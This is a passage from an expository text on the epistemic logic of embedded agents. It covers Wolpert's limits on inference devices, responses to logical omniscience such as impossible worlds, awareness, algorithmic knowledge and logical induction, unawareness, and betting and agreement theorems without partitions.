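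The question can be about where particles will be and how they will be moving, without mentioning the demon's answer. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and the demon answers at eleven. Let V be the set of all states of the universe at eleven in which it answers "yes", and let V′ be the set of states at noon that these evolve into. The universe is in V′ at noon exactly when the demon answered "yes" at eleven, so the demon cannot correctly answer the question "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?"

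Even if someone worked out the right answer and wrote it into the demon's memory in advance, the demon would still give the wrong one. A team of demons, with an overseer who passes each question to the demon best able to answer it, wouldn't help, because the whole team also counts as a device. But another device could infer what the first one cannot. Wolpert proves that for any single function, including the first device's answer, some possible device infers it.

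This limit arises because the device has to report its answer using the same "yes" or "no" that the question is about. In the partition model, the device still has the information, since its answer is part of its final state and a record of that state determines what the answer was. If the caretaker's monitor had a second lamp that came on whenever the display showed "no", the lamp would report the display's answer correctly, although the lamp could not answer every question about itself.

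A related limit applies to what Wolpert calls a "self-aware" device, which represents both its question and its answer and can answer yes or no to any of its questions. If such a device has finitely many questions, it cannot pose every question about what it is asking and answering. With n questions, there are 2n combinations of question and answer, so it would need 2n questions to ask about each combination ("Am I considering this question and answering 'yes'?"). Two such devices also cannot both pose all of these questions about each other, because each would need at least twice as many questions as the other.

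### Two devices that try to infer each other

One device infers another when it infers the other's conclusion. Wolpert's second theorem concerns pairs of devices in which every setup of the first can occur with every setup of the second. He calls such devices distinguishable. Suppose two distinguishable devices, (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂), infer each other.

1. The first device has a setup x₁ for the question "Is Y₂ = 1?" In every history where X₁ = x₁, Y₁ = Y₂.
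2. The second device has a setup x₂ for the question "Is Y₁ = −1?" In every history where X₂ = x₂, Y₂ = −Y₁.
3. Because the setups can vary independently, there is a history where X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = x₂.
4. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid of particle pairs. Each pair has a purple particle and a yellow one, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the choice of row, and its answer is the purple spin. The yellow device's setup is the choice of column, and its answer is the yellow spin. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, there must be one row in which the two spins always match and another in which they always differ. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, there must be two such columns. But the row of matching spins crosses the column of differing spins, and the spins of the pair at the crossing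 cannot both match and differ.

The theorem fails without independent setups. If a single switch sets both devices, and they always give the same answer in one switch position and opposite answers in the other, then each device infers the other.

Three devices can each infer the next in a circle even if every two of their setups are independent. Suppose three robots each have a switch at 0 or 1, and the number of switches at 1 is always even. Each robot gives the same answer as the next one if its own switch is at 0, and the opposite answer if it is at 1. Going once round the circle reverses the answer an even number of times, so the answers are consistent and each robot infers the next. Any two switches can be in any combination of positions, but together they fix the third. If all three could vary freely, exactly one might be at 1, and the answers would contradict one another. Wolpert proves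 that no such circle of any length is possible when the setups are jointly independent.

### Why physical laws make no difference

Neither proof uses any law of physics. The laws only determine which histories belong to U, and the proofs work for any U that contains the devices. The proofs also don't assume that measurements are imprecise, that chaos magnifies small errors or that calculations take time, so better instruments and unlimited computing power would not remove the limits. Gonda and colleagues contrast these limits with those in nomic toy theory, which depend on that theory's laws. The disadvantage of Wolpert's generality is that his theorems don't identify any particular quantity, such as a particle's momentum, that a device cannot measure.

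The theorems are about answers that are certain to be right, and they change in different ways when answers need only be probably right. A device that tries to infer its own answer is always right about "Is Y = 1?" and always wrong about "Is Y = −1?", so on average it does no better than a coin toss. But Wolpert also proves that two distinguishable devices can come arbitrarily close to inferring each other perfectly.

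In a simple example, two robots each have a switch that is at 0 on 99 per cent of occasions, independently of the other. They give the same answer when both switches are at 0 and opposite answers otherwise. A robot whose switch is at 1 always answers correctly when asked whether the other is saying "no". A robot whose switch is at 0 answers correctly 99 per cent of the time when asked whether the other is saying "yes", so the second theorem rules out only the last 1 per cent of accuracy.

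Wolpert finds a much stricter limit for two devices with two setups each, when all the setups are equally likely and the devices' setups are statistically independent. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect inference scores 1, the product of the two devices' accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Statistical independence alone does not guarantee a strong limit, although Wolpert suggests that it is what restores one. The robots' switches are independent, yet each robot scores 0.99. The setups also have to be equally likely, or nearly so.

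### Knowing that the sky is blue

Because a device can weakly infer the colour of the sky without ever naming the right colour, Wolpert adds further conditions to define what he calls physical knowledge. It is relative to a set of histories W. A device physically knows that Γ = γ over W if there is a way to assign a setup to each possible value of Γ that meets three conditions:

- In every history in U that has the setup for a value, the device correctly answers whether Γ has that value.
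- W contains histories with the setup for γ, and the device answers "yes" in all of them.
- For every other value, W contains histories with the setup for that value, and the device answers "no" in all of them.

In Wolpert's example, Bob knows that the sky above Greenwich is blue. W contains all the histories in which, at a certain time, the sky there is blue and cloudless and the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. U also contains histories with other skies. In each history, Bob asks himself whether the sky is a particular colour and answers "yes" or "no".

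The first condition requires his answers to be right under every sky in U, not just those in W, because he cannot know beforehand that the actual history is in W. The second requires W to include histories in which he asks whether the sky is blue, and he must answer "yes" in all of them. The third requires W to also include histories in which he asks whether it is green, others in which he asks whether it is red, and so on, and he must answer "no" in all of them.

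Bob asks only one question in any one history, so his knowledge depends on what he would have answered if he had asked something else. The definition therefore needs W, which holds the sky fixed while his question varies. But this means that whether Bob knows that the sky is blue in the actual history depends on the choice of W. If W contained only that history, he would not know it, because W would contain no history in which he asks about green. If W were widened to include histories in which the sky is red and he asks whether it is blue, he would again not know it, because he would answer "no" in them. A Kripke model determines for each world whether Bob knows that the sky is blue, but here the modeller must first choose W.

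The definition also fails to exclude Wolpert's rock on the moon. Suppose the rock is hot exactly when it is in sunlight. Let its setup be whether a meteorite has left a crater in it, and let its conclusion be "yes" if it is hot without a crater or cold with one. The conclusion correctly answers "Is it in sunlight?" when there is no crater and "Is it in the dark?" when there is one. If the rock can be in sunlight with or without a crater, it meets all three conditions for knowing that it is in sunlight over the sunlit histories. To exclude it, we would have to decide which physical features count as questions and answers, and the definition leaves that decision to the modeller.

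### Truth, control and introspection

Axiom T holds for physical knowledge if the fact in question is constant over W. Suppose Bob knows over W that the sky is blue. By the second condition, W contains a history in which he asks whether it is blue and answers "yes". By the first condition, his answer is right, so the sky is blue in that history. If its colour is the same throughout W, it is blue in every history in W.

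When the fact varies within W, a device can know contradictory things. Suppose a controller can open or close a valve and has four setups:

| Setup | Valve | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | "Is it open?" | Yes |
| 2 | Open | "Is it closed?" | No |
| 3 | Closed | "Is it closed?" | Yes |
| 4 | Closed | "Is it open?" | No |

Let W contain all four kinds of history. The controller knows over W that the valve is open, using setups 1 and 2, and also that the valve is closed, using setups 3 and 4. The valve is never both open and closed, and every answer is correct. Wolpert allows this so that the definition can cover control as well as observation. But the controller's ability over W to make either statement true is not what epistemic logic means by knowledge. If W contains only the histories in which the valve is open, the contradiction disappears.

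For introspection, Wolpert represents "the device knows E" as an event, the set of all histories that have any of the setups the device can use to know E. He argues that a device that knows E also knows this event, but the argument works only if those setups never occur when E is false. Take a thermometer with just two settings, "Is it 10 degrees?" and "Is it something other than 10 degrees?" The thermometer knows that the temperature is 10 degrees over the histories in which that is true. But every history has one of the two settings, so by Wolpert's definition every history, including those at 5 degrees, belongs to the event that the thermometer knows it is 10 degrees. This event is true throughout U, and no device can infer a function with only one value, so positive introspection fails for the thermometer.

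Wolpert does not formulate negative introspection for physical knowledge, and he says it cannot hold in Aumann's framework either. The claim about Aumann's framework is mistaken, because negative introspection (axiom 5) holds in every partition model.

### What a thermometer does not know

S5 includes the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in every world. Physical knowledge excludes such truths because Γ must have at least two values. Even without that requirement, the tank monitor would not know that the tank is either empty, half full or full, because none of its questions gets the answer "yes" in every history.

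A device can also fail to know what follows from something it knows. Wolpert's example is a thermometer that can tell whether the temperature is 10 degrees but not whether it is above freezing. With the two settings described above, it gives these answers at three possible temperatures:

| Question | 10 degrees | 5 degrees | −5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it 10 degrees?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Is it something other than 10 degrees?" | No | Yes | Yes |

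The thermometer could infer whether it is above freezing only if one of its settings gave "yes", "yes" and "no" at these temperatures, and neither does. So when it is 10 degrees, the thermometer knows that it is 10 degrees but not that it is above freezing. A person who reads "yes" on the display can work out that it is above freezing, but Wolpert does not count that as the thermometer's knowledge.

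This example does not quite refute axiom K, which applies only if the agent also knows the implication. "If it is 10 degrees, it is above freezing" is true in every history, so it is one of the truths the thermometer cannot know. A counterexample to K needs an implication that could have been false. Suppose a tank monitor has four questions: "Is the pump on?", "Is it true that if the pump is on, the level is rising?", and the opposite of each. It always answers correctly. The pump can be on or off whether or not the level is rising. Let W be the set of histories in which the pump is on and the level is rising. The monitor knows over W that the pump is on, and that if the pump is on, the level is rising.

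But it does not know that the level is rising, because none of its questions has "yes" as the right answer exactly when the level is rising. "Is the pump on?" can get "yes" while the tank leaks and the level falls. The question about the implication gets "yes" when the pump is off and the level is steady. The two opposite questions get "no" when the pump is on and the level is rising.

In both examples, the device lacks knowledge because it has to answer correctly outside W as well as inside it. For the same reason, a device can know "A and B" without knowing A. To avoid this result, Wolpert suggests a weaker definition, under which a "yes" to the known value must be correct in every history, but a "no" only has to be correct within W. The thermometer then knows that it is above freezing, because a "yes" to "Is it 10 degrees?" guarantees this. Under this definition, a device knows everything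 that follows from any single truth it knows, apart from what is true in every history. It still need not know what follows from two truths together, and the tank monitor still does not know that the level is rising.

Even the original definition does not solve one of the problems that Wolpert uses to motivate it. Suppose someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and honestly tells an agent the product. In the partition model, the agent then knows the two primes, even if no computer could find them, which Wolpert calls absurd. But each product comes from only one pair of primes, so if N is the product of p and q, the questions "Is the product N?" and "Are the primes p and q?" have the same answer in every history. A setup that answers one correctly also answers the other correctly, and the definition requires nothing more. A device that physically knows the product therefore physically knows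 the primes, whether or not it can calculate them.

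## Logical omniscience and limited computation

In every Kripke model, as in Wolpert's theory, an agent who knows the product of two primes also knows the primes, even if the accessibility relation is not transitive. This is far from true of physical agents. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product within a human lifetime.

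Suppose a robot learns that 8,633 is the product of two primes. The smaller prime must be less than 93, because 93 × 93 is more than 8,633. This leaves 24 candidates, the primes from 2 to 89. The robot divides 8,633 by each candidate in order, but has time for only 20 divisions. It gets as far as 71 without finding a factor, so 73, 79, 83 and 89 remain. Let q be "the smaller prime ends in 9". This is true, since 8,633 is 89 × 97, but the robot cannot tell.

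### Why changing the accessibility relation does not help

Agents in Kripke models are logically omniscient because they know whatever is true at every world accessible to them, and if p and p → q are true at all of those worlds, so is q.

The robot knows p because someone told it. In a Kripke model, it also knows p → q, because 8,633 has the same prime factors in every possible world. The robot therefore knows q in the model before it does any division.

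Changing the accessibility relation cannot prevent this. Removing worlds from an information set can only add to what the agent knows. Adding worlds may take away the robot's knowledge of p, if the product is different in some of them, but never its knowledge of p → q, which even an agent that could rule out nothing would know. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, conclude that possible-worlds models suit only ideal knowers. Bonnay and Égré's centred semantics has the same problem, because their clause for K also requires truth throughout a set of worlds.

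Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first responded by changing his terminology. He argued that someone who knows the axioms of a theory but misses a distant consequence is not inconsistent, but that denying the consequence would be "indefensible". Critics replied that using this word treats a limit on the agent's abilities as a fault in the proposition.

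The proof assumes that the laws of logic hold in every accessible world and that the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. A modeller must give up at least one of these assumptions to avoid the result.

### Impossible worlds

In the 1970s, Hintikka gave up the first assumption by allowing "impossible possible worlds". Halpern and Pucella present a general version in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Each impossible world has a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is on the list. So p and p → q can both be true at an impossible world where q is not. The clause for K is unchanged, but the accessible worlds may now include impossible ones.

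The modeller can represent the robot's knowledge with 24 worlds, one for each candidate for the smaller prime factor of 8,633. In 23 of these worlds, that factor is a number that does not actually divide 8,633. Each failed division rules out one world. After 20 divisions, four worlds remain, and q is true in only two of them, so the robot does not know q. After 23 divisions, only the world with 89 would remain, and the robot would know q.

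Impossible worlds can also represent the robot's uncertainty as a probability. If the four remaining worlds are equally likely, q has a probability of 1/2. With only possible worlds, its probability would be 1 from the start.

It is hard to say which impossible worlds an agent considers possible. If the lists can contain anything, the robot might know "the product is odd and greater than 8,000" without knowing that the product is odd. Halpern and Pucella prove that the most general version of the model has no laws of knowledge beyond those of propositional logic. They suggest starting from a description of the situation that leaves out how multiplication works, and including every world that fits it. A simple test then removes the worlds that the agent can recognise as impossible, and an agent with more resources can use a stricter test. The robot's test is trial division, so the algorithm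 explains what the robot knows, and the impossible worlds only represent the result.

### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept all worlds possible and added a second condition for knowledge. Each world w has an awareness set A(w), which contains the sentences that the agent is aware of there:

> The agent explicitly knows q at w if and only if Kq is true at w and q is in A(w).

K now stands for implicit knowledge. If the modeller leaves q out of the robot's awareness set, the robot knows q implicitly but not explicitly. Halpern and Pucella recommend this approach when the details of an agent's reasoning are unknown or unimportant. For example, if Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message, she can include some worlds where the eavesdropper is aware of the message's contents and others where it is not, without modelling how the code is broken.

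The approach works less well for factoring. Economists usually take an agent to be aware of a sentence if it has the concepts the sentence uses. The robot has the concepts of a prime and a last digit, and it is trying to find out whether q is true. So q belongs in its awareness set, and the robot counts as explicitly knowing q before it has worked q out. To avoid this, the modeller would have to say that the robot becomes aware of q only when it has worked q out, but the model does not determine when that happens.

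Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, identify another problem with Fagin and Halpern's definition. In their example, two students must answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both implicitly know everything the proof requires, but one is unaware of a theorem about exterior angles and of the intermediate result that depends on it. She is aware of the proposition that x is 30 degrees, since the question states it. By the definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer, although she cannot derive it.

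To correct this, Kubono and Tojo add a second kind of indistinguishability, between worlds that differ only in propositions the agent is unaware of. An agent explicitly knows a proposition if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she can reach by a chain of steps of either kind. The student cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the intermediate result is false. In that world she could not rule out a third where x is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

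The chains produce a new, coarser partition. Explicit knowledge therefore obeys axioms T and 4, and obeys axiom 5 for every proposition the agent is aware of. Kubono and Tojo's logic limits omniscience while keeping nearly all of S5's introspection, which shows that omniscience and introspection are separate assumptions. But the logic does not help the robot, because an agent that is aware of a logical consequence of its explicit knowledge still explicitly knows that consequence. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave out limits on computation, such as those of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

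### Truth in every accessible world without knowledge

Sergei Artemov's *Knowing the Model*, which builds worlds from complete lists of sentences, gives up the second assumption directly. Suppose an agent knows the axioms of arithmetic but not a theorem F that nobody has proved yet. A Kripke model would need a world where the axioms are true and F is false, but such a world would be inconsistent. Artemov can instead put both F and "the agent does not know F" on every list.

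In Artemov's view, we can infer that an agent knows F from the fact that F is true in every accessible world only if the agent knows the model. Kripke models are the special case in which the model is common knowledge. They are a minority even in very simple settings. For example, with one agent and one basic sentence, S5 allows four complete, consistent lists of sentences. These can form 15 models, of which only seven are Kripke models.

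This framework can represent the robot's ignorance of q, but only if the robot does not know p → q. Each list must still be consistent with S5, so a list that contains Kp and K(p → q) also contains Kq. S5 also requires the robot to know every truth of propositional logic, and this alone brings the factoring problem back. We can describe a multiplication circuit in propositional logic with one basic sentence for each binary digit. Suppose the robot knows this description and the digits of the product, and also knows that neither input is 1 and that the first is the smaller. The digits of the smaller prime then follow by propositional logic, so the robot must know them.

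### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi replaced the Kripke clause with a computation. The agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows the sentence if the algorithm returns "Yes". An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that the agent implicitly knows and "No" only for sentences that it does not.

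The robot's algorithm could do its divisions and then return "Yes" to q if all the remaining candidates end in 9, "No" if none do, and "?" otherwise. With a limit of 20 divisions it returns "?", and with 23 it returns "Yes". This definition connects knowledge to what the agent can compute, as an account of embedded agents should. Halpern and Pucella use it to analyse security protocols in which an adversary can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it has, but cannot break the encryption.

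It can also separate facts about the same number by how hard they are to find out. Michael Rabin's test for whether n is prime picks a random number below n and does a quick calculation with it. The result is always 0 if n is prime, but it is 1 for at least half of the possible choices if n is composite. A single 1 therefore proves that n is composite without revealing its factors, so an agent can know that a huge number is composite long before it can factor the number.

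A result of 0 is less conclusive. If n is composite, the chance of twenty 0s in a row is less than one in a million. But Halpern and Pucella treat such results as evidence, not proof, that n is prime, because the probability that n is prime also depends on how likely n was to be prime before the tests.

The main objection to algorithmic knowledge is that it has no general laws of its own. An unsound algorithm can return "Yes" for any statement. Even with a sound one, "the agent knows that n is prime" means only that one particular algorithm returns "Yes".

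The wording of the question also matters. If someone asks the robot whether 89 is a factor of 8,633, it can check with one division and return "Yes". By the definition, it therefore knows that 89 is a factor even if nobody asks and it would never have tried 89 on its own. Asking whether q is true avoids this problem because the question doesn't name a candidate. Kubono and Tojo similarly distinguish asking whether an angle is 30 degrees from asking how large it is.

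A modeller also has to consider more than one number, because factoring is difficult only for a method that has to work on many products. If the product is 8,633 in every world of the model, a program that always returns "Yes" to q is sound.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Kurt Konolige's approach, as Halpern and Pucella describe it, gives the agent an initial set of sentences and inference rules. The agent knows whatever it can derive with these rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows from the initial sentences. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* (2006), Riccardo Pucella uses the agent's observations as the starting point. Such rules limit the kinds of inference an agent can make, but not the number. If the robot's rules let it divide by any prime, it counts as knowing the factors of every product it hears about, however large.

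To limit the number of inferences, let S₀ be the set of sentences that the agent starts with. Let Sₙ₊₁ contain everything in Sₙ, plus whatever the agent can derive from Sₙ by applying one rule once. Write Kₙp for "p is in Sₙ". If the rules allow the agent to infer q from p and p → q, axiom K becomes:

> Kₙp ∧ Kₙ(p → q) → Kₙ₊₁q

Drawing a consequence now takes one more step, so the agent is not omniscient at any given time. But in each step, the agent still makes every inference it can from the sentences it has. The robot would complete all 23 divisions in the first step. If a rule lets an agent join any two sentences with "and", ten sentences grow to 110 after one step, 12,110 after two and more than 146 million after three.

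A realistic model would have to count inferences and specify which one the agent makes next. It would then be a model of algorithmic knowledge with a time limit. The modeller would also have to decide what counts as a step, since a division could count as one step or as a hundred operations on binary digits.

### Logical induction

Algorithmic knowledge and step counting do not specify how confident the robot should be in q while it is still working. Ordinary probability theory doesn't either, because it requires anyone who is certain of p to be certain of everything that follows from p. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for the probabilities an agent assigns before it has a proof.

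"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The agent computes new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the day's prices. The paper considers only efficient traders, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

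*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as an agent that no efficient trader exploits. On each day, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem prover.

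Suppose the agent prices a share in each of the 24 candidates for the smaller prime at 5 cents. A trader can sell it one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out only $1, because exactly one candidate is right. A single profit of this kind is harmless, but if the agent kept making the same mistake with other products of primes, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to make the prices add up to about $1, even for numbers it has not yet factored.

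Logical inductors also learn statistical patterns. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, because a trader could profit from any lasting difference.

The price of each sentence converges, since a trader could otherwise keep profiting by buying it at low prices and selling it at high ones. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with provable sentences at $1, refutable ones at $0, and all others strictly in between.

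Logical inductors also learn their own current prices. The price of a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents. Prices slightly above or below 50 cents avoid the kind of contradiction that arises in the knower paradox, where the agent must either know a sentence or not.

But the robot has only one number to factor and 20 divisions to do it with, and logical induction does not determine what it should believe about q at that point. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so it allows any finite number of bad prices. If random numbers replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor.

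Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, does not select which questions to work on, and has poor bounds on how quickly its prices converge. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also needs more and more memory as it runs, so no agent with a fixed memory can be a logical inductor. Such an agent could at most imitate one for a while, without the guarantees.

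### Unawareness

The robot understands the question it cannot answer. An agent may also fail to know something because it has never thought of it, as when the caretaker has no idea that her tank has an overflow valve. In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that standard state-space models cannot represent this kind of ignorance. Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, lists the properties they proposed for unawareness, which imply the following:

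- Whenever she is unaware of E, she lacks knowledge of E and also does not know that she lacks it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of U(E).

Suppose she also knows whatever is true in every world. It follows that she is never unaware of anything:

1. Suppose she is unaware of E at w. By the third property, she is unaware of U(E) at w.
2. By the first property, applied to U(E), she does not know at w that she does not know U(E).
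3. By the second property, she does not know U(E) in any world. "She does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every world.
4. So she knows at w that she does not know U(E), which contradicts step 2.

The proof uses neither transitivity nor introspection about knowledge, so using tolerance relations does not avoid the result. Schipper, Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier avoid it by using several sets of worlds, some with richer vocabularies than others. The only worlds the caretaker considers possible are ones whose descriptions do not mention an overflow valve. In those worlds, "the valve is open" is neither true nor false. Positive introspection still holds in these models, and negative introspection holds for events the caretaker is aware of.

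Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, instead drops the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in every world, so K(W) may leave out some worlds. Rathke assumes only that knowledge is true, K(E) ⊆ E, and monotonic (if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F)). It follows that the agent never knows that she is in a world outside K(W). Any world where she knew this would have to be outside K(W), because knowledge is true, and also inside K(W), because every event is a subset of W and knowledge is monotonic. She may later learn that she used to be in such a world, but the same argument then applies to her new state of knowledge. Rathke concludes that she cannot know whether she knows everything.

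The theorem is correct, but it does not support this conclusion. By monotonicity, an agent who knows any event also knows W, so outside K(W) she knows nothing. The theorem therefore shows only that no agent can know that she knows nothing. An agent can still know that there is something she does not know. For example, when the lamp is on, the caretaker knows that she does not know whether the tank is full.

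## Decisions and agreement without partitions

An agent that acts on intransitive information can do worse than one that knows nothing. Suppose the caretaker's gauge has three equally likely levels, 1, 2 and 3, and she cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. A stranger offers her a bet that pays $3 if the level is 2 and loses $2 if it is 1 or 3. She looks at the gauge, averages the payoff over the levels she cannot rule out, and accepts if the average is positive.

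| Level | Payoff of the bet | Levels she cannot rule out | Average payoff over those levels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1, 2 | +1/2 | Accept |
| 2 | +3 | 1, 2, 3 | −1/3 | Decline |
| 3 | −2 | 2, 3 | +1/2 | Accept |

She accepts exactly when she is going to lose. Her average result is (−2 + 0 − 2)/3 = −4/3, a loss of about $1.33 to the stranger, who knows nothing about the level. If she had not looked, she would have averaged over all three levels, declined, and lost nothing.

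### When information cannot hurt

A partition would have protected her. Suppose she could tell level 3 from the other two but could not tell 1 from 2. She would accept in the cell {1, 2} and decline in the cell {3}, for an average gain of (−2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1/3. In general, an agent with a partition chooses the best action for each cell. The action it would have chosen without any information is still available in every cell, so on average the agent does at least as well in each cell as it would have with that action. Because the cells include every world exactly once, the overall result is the weighted average of the results in the cells, so the agent also does at least as well overall.

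This last step fails for the gauge because the information sets overlap. The $3 win at level 2 counts in favour of accepting at both level 1 and level 3, but she declines at level 2, so she never collects it.

Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, worked out exactly which kinds of information can never hurt an agent. There are three conditions:

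- *Nondelusion.* The agent never rules out the actual world (axiom T).
- *Knowing that you know.* This is positive introspection (axiom 4).
- *Nestedness.* If two information sets overlap, one of them contains the other.

If all three conditions hold, an agent that acts on the information does at least as well on average as it would by acting on any coarser partition, whatever the available actions, their payoffs and the agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with). If any condition fails, the information makes the agent worse off for some prior and some bet.

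| Kind of information | Nondelusion | Knowing that you know | Nestedness | Can it hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caretaker who ignores a dark lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who remembers only good news | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intransitive tolerance relation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The conditions do not include negative introspection. The caretaker who draws no conclusion from a dark lamp may miss some good bets, but she never does worse than she would with no information.

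The third row is based on Geanakoplos's example of someone who forgets bad news. Suppose she receives two reports, at least one of which is good, and remembers only the good ones. If only one is good, she remembers that one and cannot rule out that the other was good too. Suppose also that both are good with probability 3/7, and that each of the two mixed cases has probability 2/7. A bet that wins $1 when both reports are good and loses $1 otherwise then looks favourable whatever she remembers, so she always accepts it and loses a seventh of a dollar on average. According to Geanakoplos, nestedness amounts to remembering a list in a fixed order, so that the agent may remember more or less of it but always starts from the same end.

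An intransitive tolerance relation always violates two of the conditions, knowing that you know and nestedness. Suppose the agent cannot tell w from v or v from u, but can tell w from u. Knowing that you know fails because the relation is intransitive. Nestedness fails because the information sets of w and u overlap at v, but neither contains the other. If w, v and u are equally likely and nothing else can happen, the caretaker's bet produces the same loss. Every intransitive tolerance relation therefore exposes an agent to some bet of this kind, provided the agent averages over its information set as the caretaker does.

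### Is the caretaker updating badly?

One reply is that the caretaker loses because she draws the wrong conclusion from her information. At level 1 she conditions on the level being 1 or 2, but she has this information set only at level 1. If she conditioned on having received it, she would conclude that the level is 1 and decline. At level 2 she would accept and gain $1 on average. Geanakoplos agrees that an agent aware of its own errors would refine its information into a partition this way. But this reasoning again inverts information sets, and anyone who accepts the tolerance relation denies that she can identify the set she has.

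The reply is more convincing when the gauge can look different on different occasions. Suppose it always looks to her like "1 or 2" or like "2 or 3", and that level 2 produces each appearance half the time. When it looks like "1 or 2", she can rule out neither level, but level 1 has probability 2/3 because it always produces this appearance and level 2 does so only half the time. The bet would then lose her a third of a dollar on average, so she declines. By symmetry she also declines when the gauge looks like "2 or 3". If she ignored how often each level produces each appearance, she would accept every time and lose a third of a dollar on average. In this version her appearances partition the worlds, and her only possible mistake is about probabilities.

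Geanakoplos proves that any agent without a partition behaves like an agent that has one but starts from the wrong prior. For the three-level gauge, we can treat each of the seven combinations of an information set and a level in it as a separate world. The caretaker behaves as if all seven were equally likely, although only three can occur, one for each level. Level 2 appears in three combinations and the other levels in two each, so she gives too much weight to level 2, where she would win.

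Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, shows how much consistency it takes to force a partition. An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it has after receiving its information. Fukuda imposes three conditions:

- The agent's posteriors, averaged over all worlds, equal its prior.
- The agent gives probability 1 to its information set.
- If the agent cannot rule out v at w, its posterior is the same at v as at w.

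Fukuda proves, without assuming anything else about the information sets, that they must form a partition, except possibly for differences of probability zero. The posterior must also be the ordinary conditional probability given the cell. If there are countably many worlds and each has positive probability, the partition is exact.

The caretaker violates both the first and the third condition. Her probability for level 2 is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 at the three levels, which averages to 4/9 instead of 1/3. She could correct the average without acquiring a partition. For example, she could give probability 2/3 to level 1 and 1/3 to level 2 when at level 1, 1/3 to each level when at level 2, and 1/3 to level 2 and 2/3 to level 3 when at level 3. Her posteriors would then average to her prior, and she would decline the stranger's bet at every level. But she would still lose on other bets. If the payoffs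 at the three levels were −$1, +$3 and −$10, she would accept only at level 1, where she loses $1.

She still does not meet the third condition, which in effect requires that she know her own probabilities. Philosophers who reject KK have no reason to grant this condition. Fukuda's theorem therefore does not refute them, but it rules out combining intransitive information, posteriors that average to the prior, and agents who always know their own degrees of belief.

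They can also separate what the evidence supports from what the agent should do. According to Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Williamson holds that conditioning on what someone knows determines how strongly their evidence supports a proposition, but he does not claim that this determines how confident they should be. Williamson could say that the caretaker's evidence at level 1 favours the bet and still advise her to decline. She can work out before looking that acting on her information set loses money on average, so she could decide in advance to refuse the bet whatever she sees, as an agent using updateless decision theory would.

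If the caretaker is a physical agent, the example has a more basic difficulty. She always accepts at level 1 and declines at level 2, so her behaviour distinguishes two levels that she supposedly cannot tell apart. Anyone who saw her accept could infer that the level was not 2. Geanakoplos points out that an agent that knew its own plan and noticed its choice could infer the same. The caretaker would then withdraw her bet. She keeps losing only if she accepts at level 1 without knowing that she is accepting, because for all she knows the level is 2 and she is declining.

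A machine could be like this if the part that places bets received a signal that the part monitoring the bets did not. But if a machine's choice depends on a single record, and it uses the correct probabilities given that record, the argument for partitions applies and information cannot hurt it on average. When an embedded agent loses money by learning something, either it has the wrong probabilities or one of its parts lacks information that another part uses.

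### The agreement theorem

Partitions also restrict how agents can disagree. Two agents have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and have common knowledge of the probabilities they now give to an event A, then those probabilities are equal. In his phrase, they cannot agree to disagree, even if their information is quite different. The proof uses the same averaging over cells as before:

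1. Starting from the actual world, collect every world that a chain of steps can reach, where each step stays inside a cell of one agent or the other. Call this set M. An event is common knowledge exactly when it includes all of M.
2. M is made up of whole cells of the first agent's partition. Since it is common knowledge that this agent's probability for A is q₁, the probability of A is q₁ in each of these cells.
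3. Averaging over the cells, the probability of A given M is also q₁.
4. M is made up of whole cells of the second agent's partition too, so the same reasoning shows that the probability of A given M is q₂. Hence q₁ = q₂.

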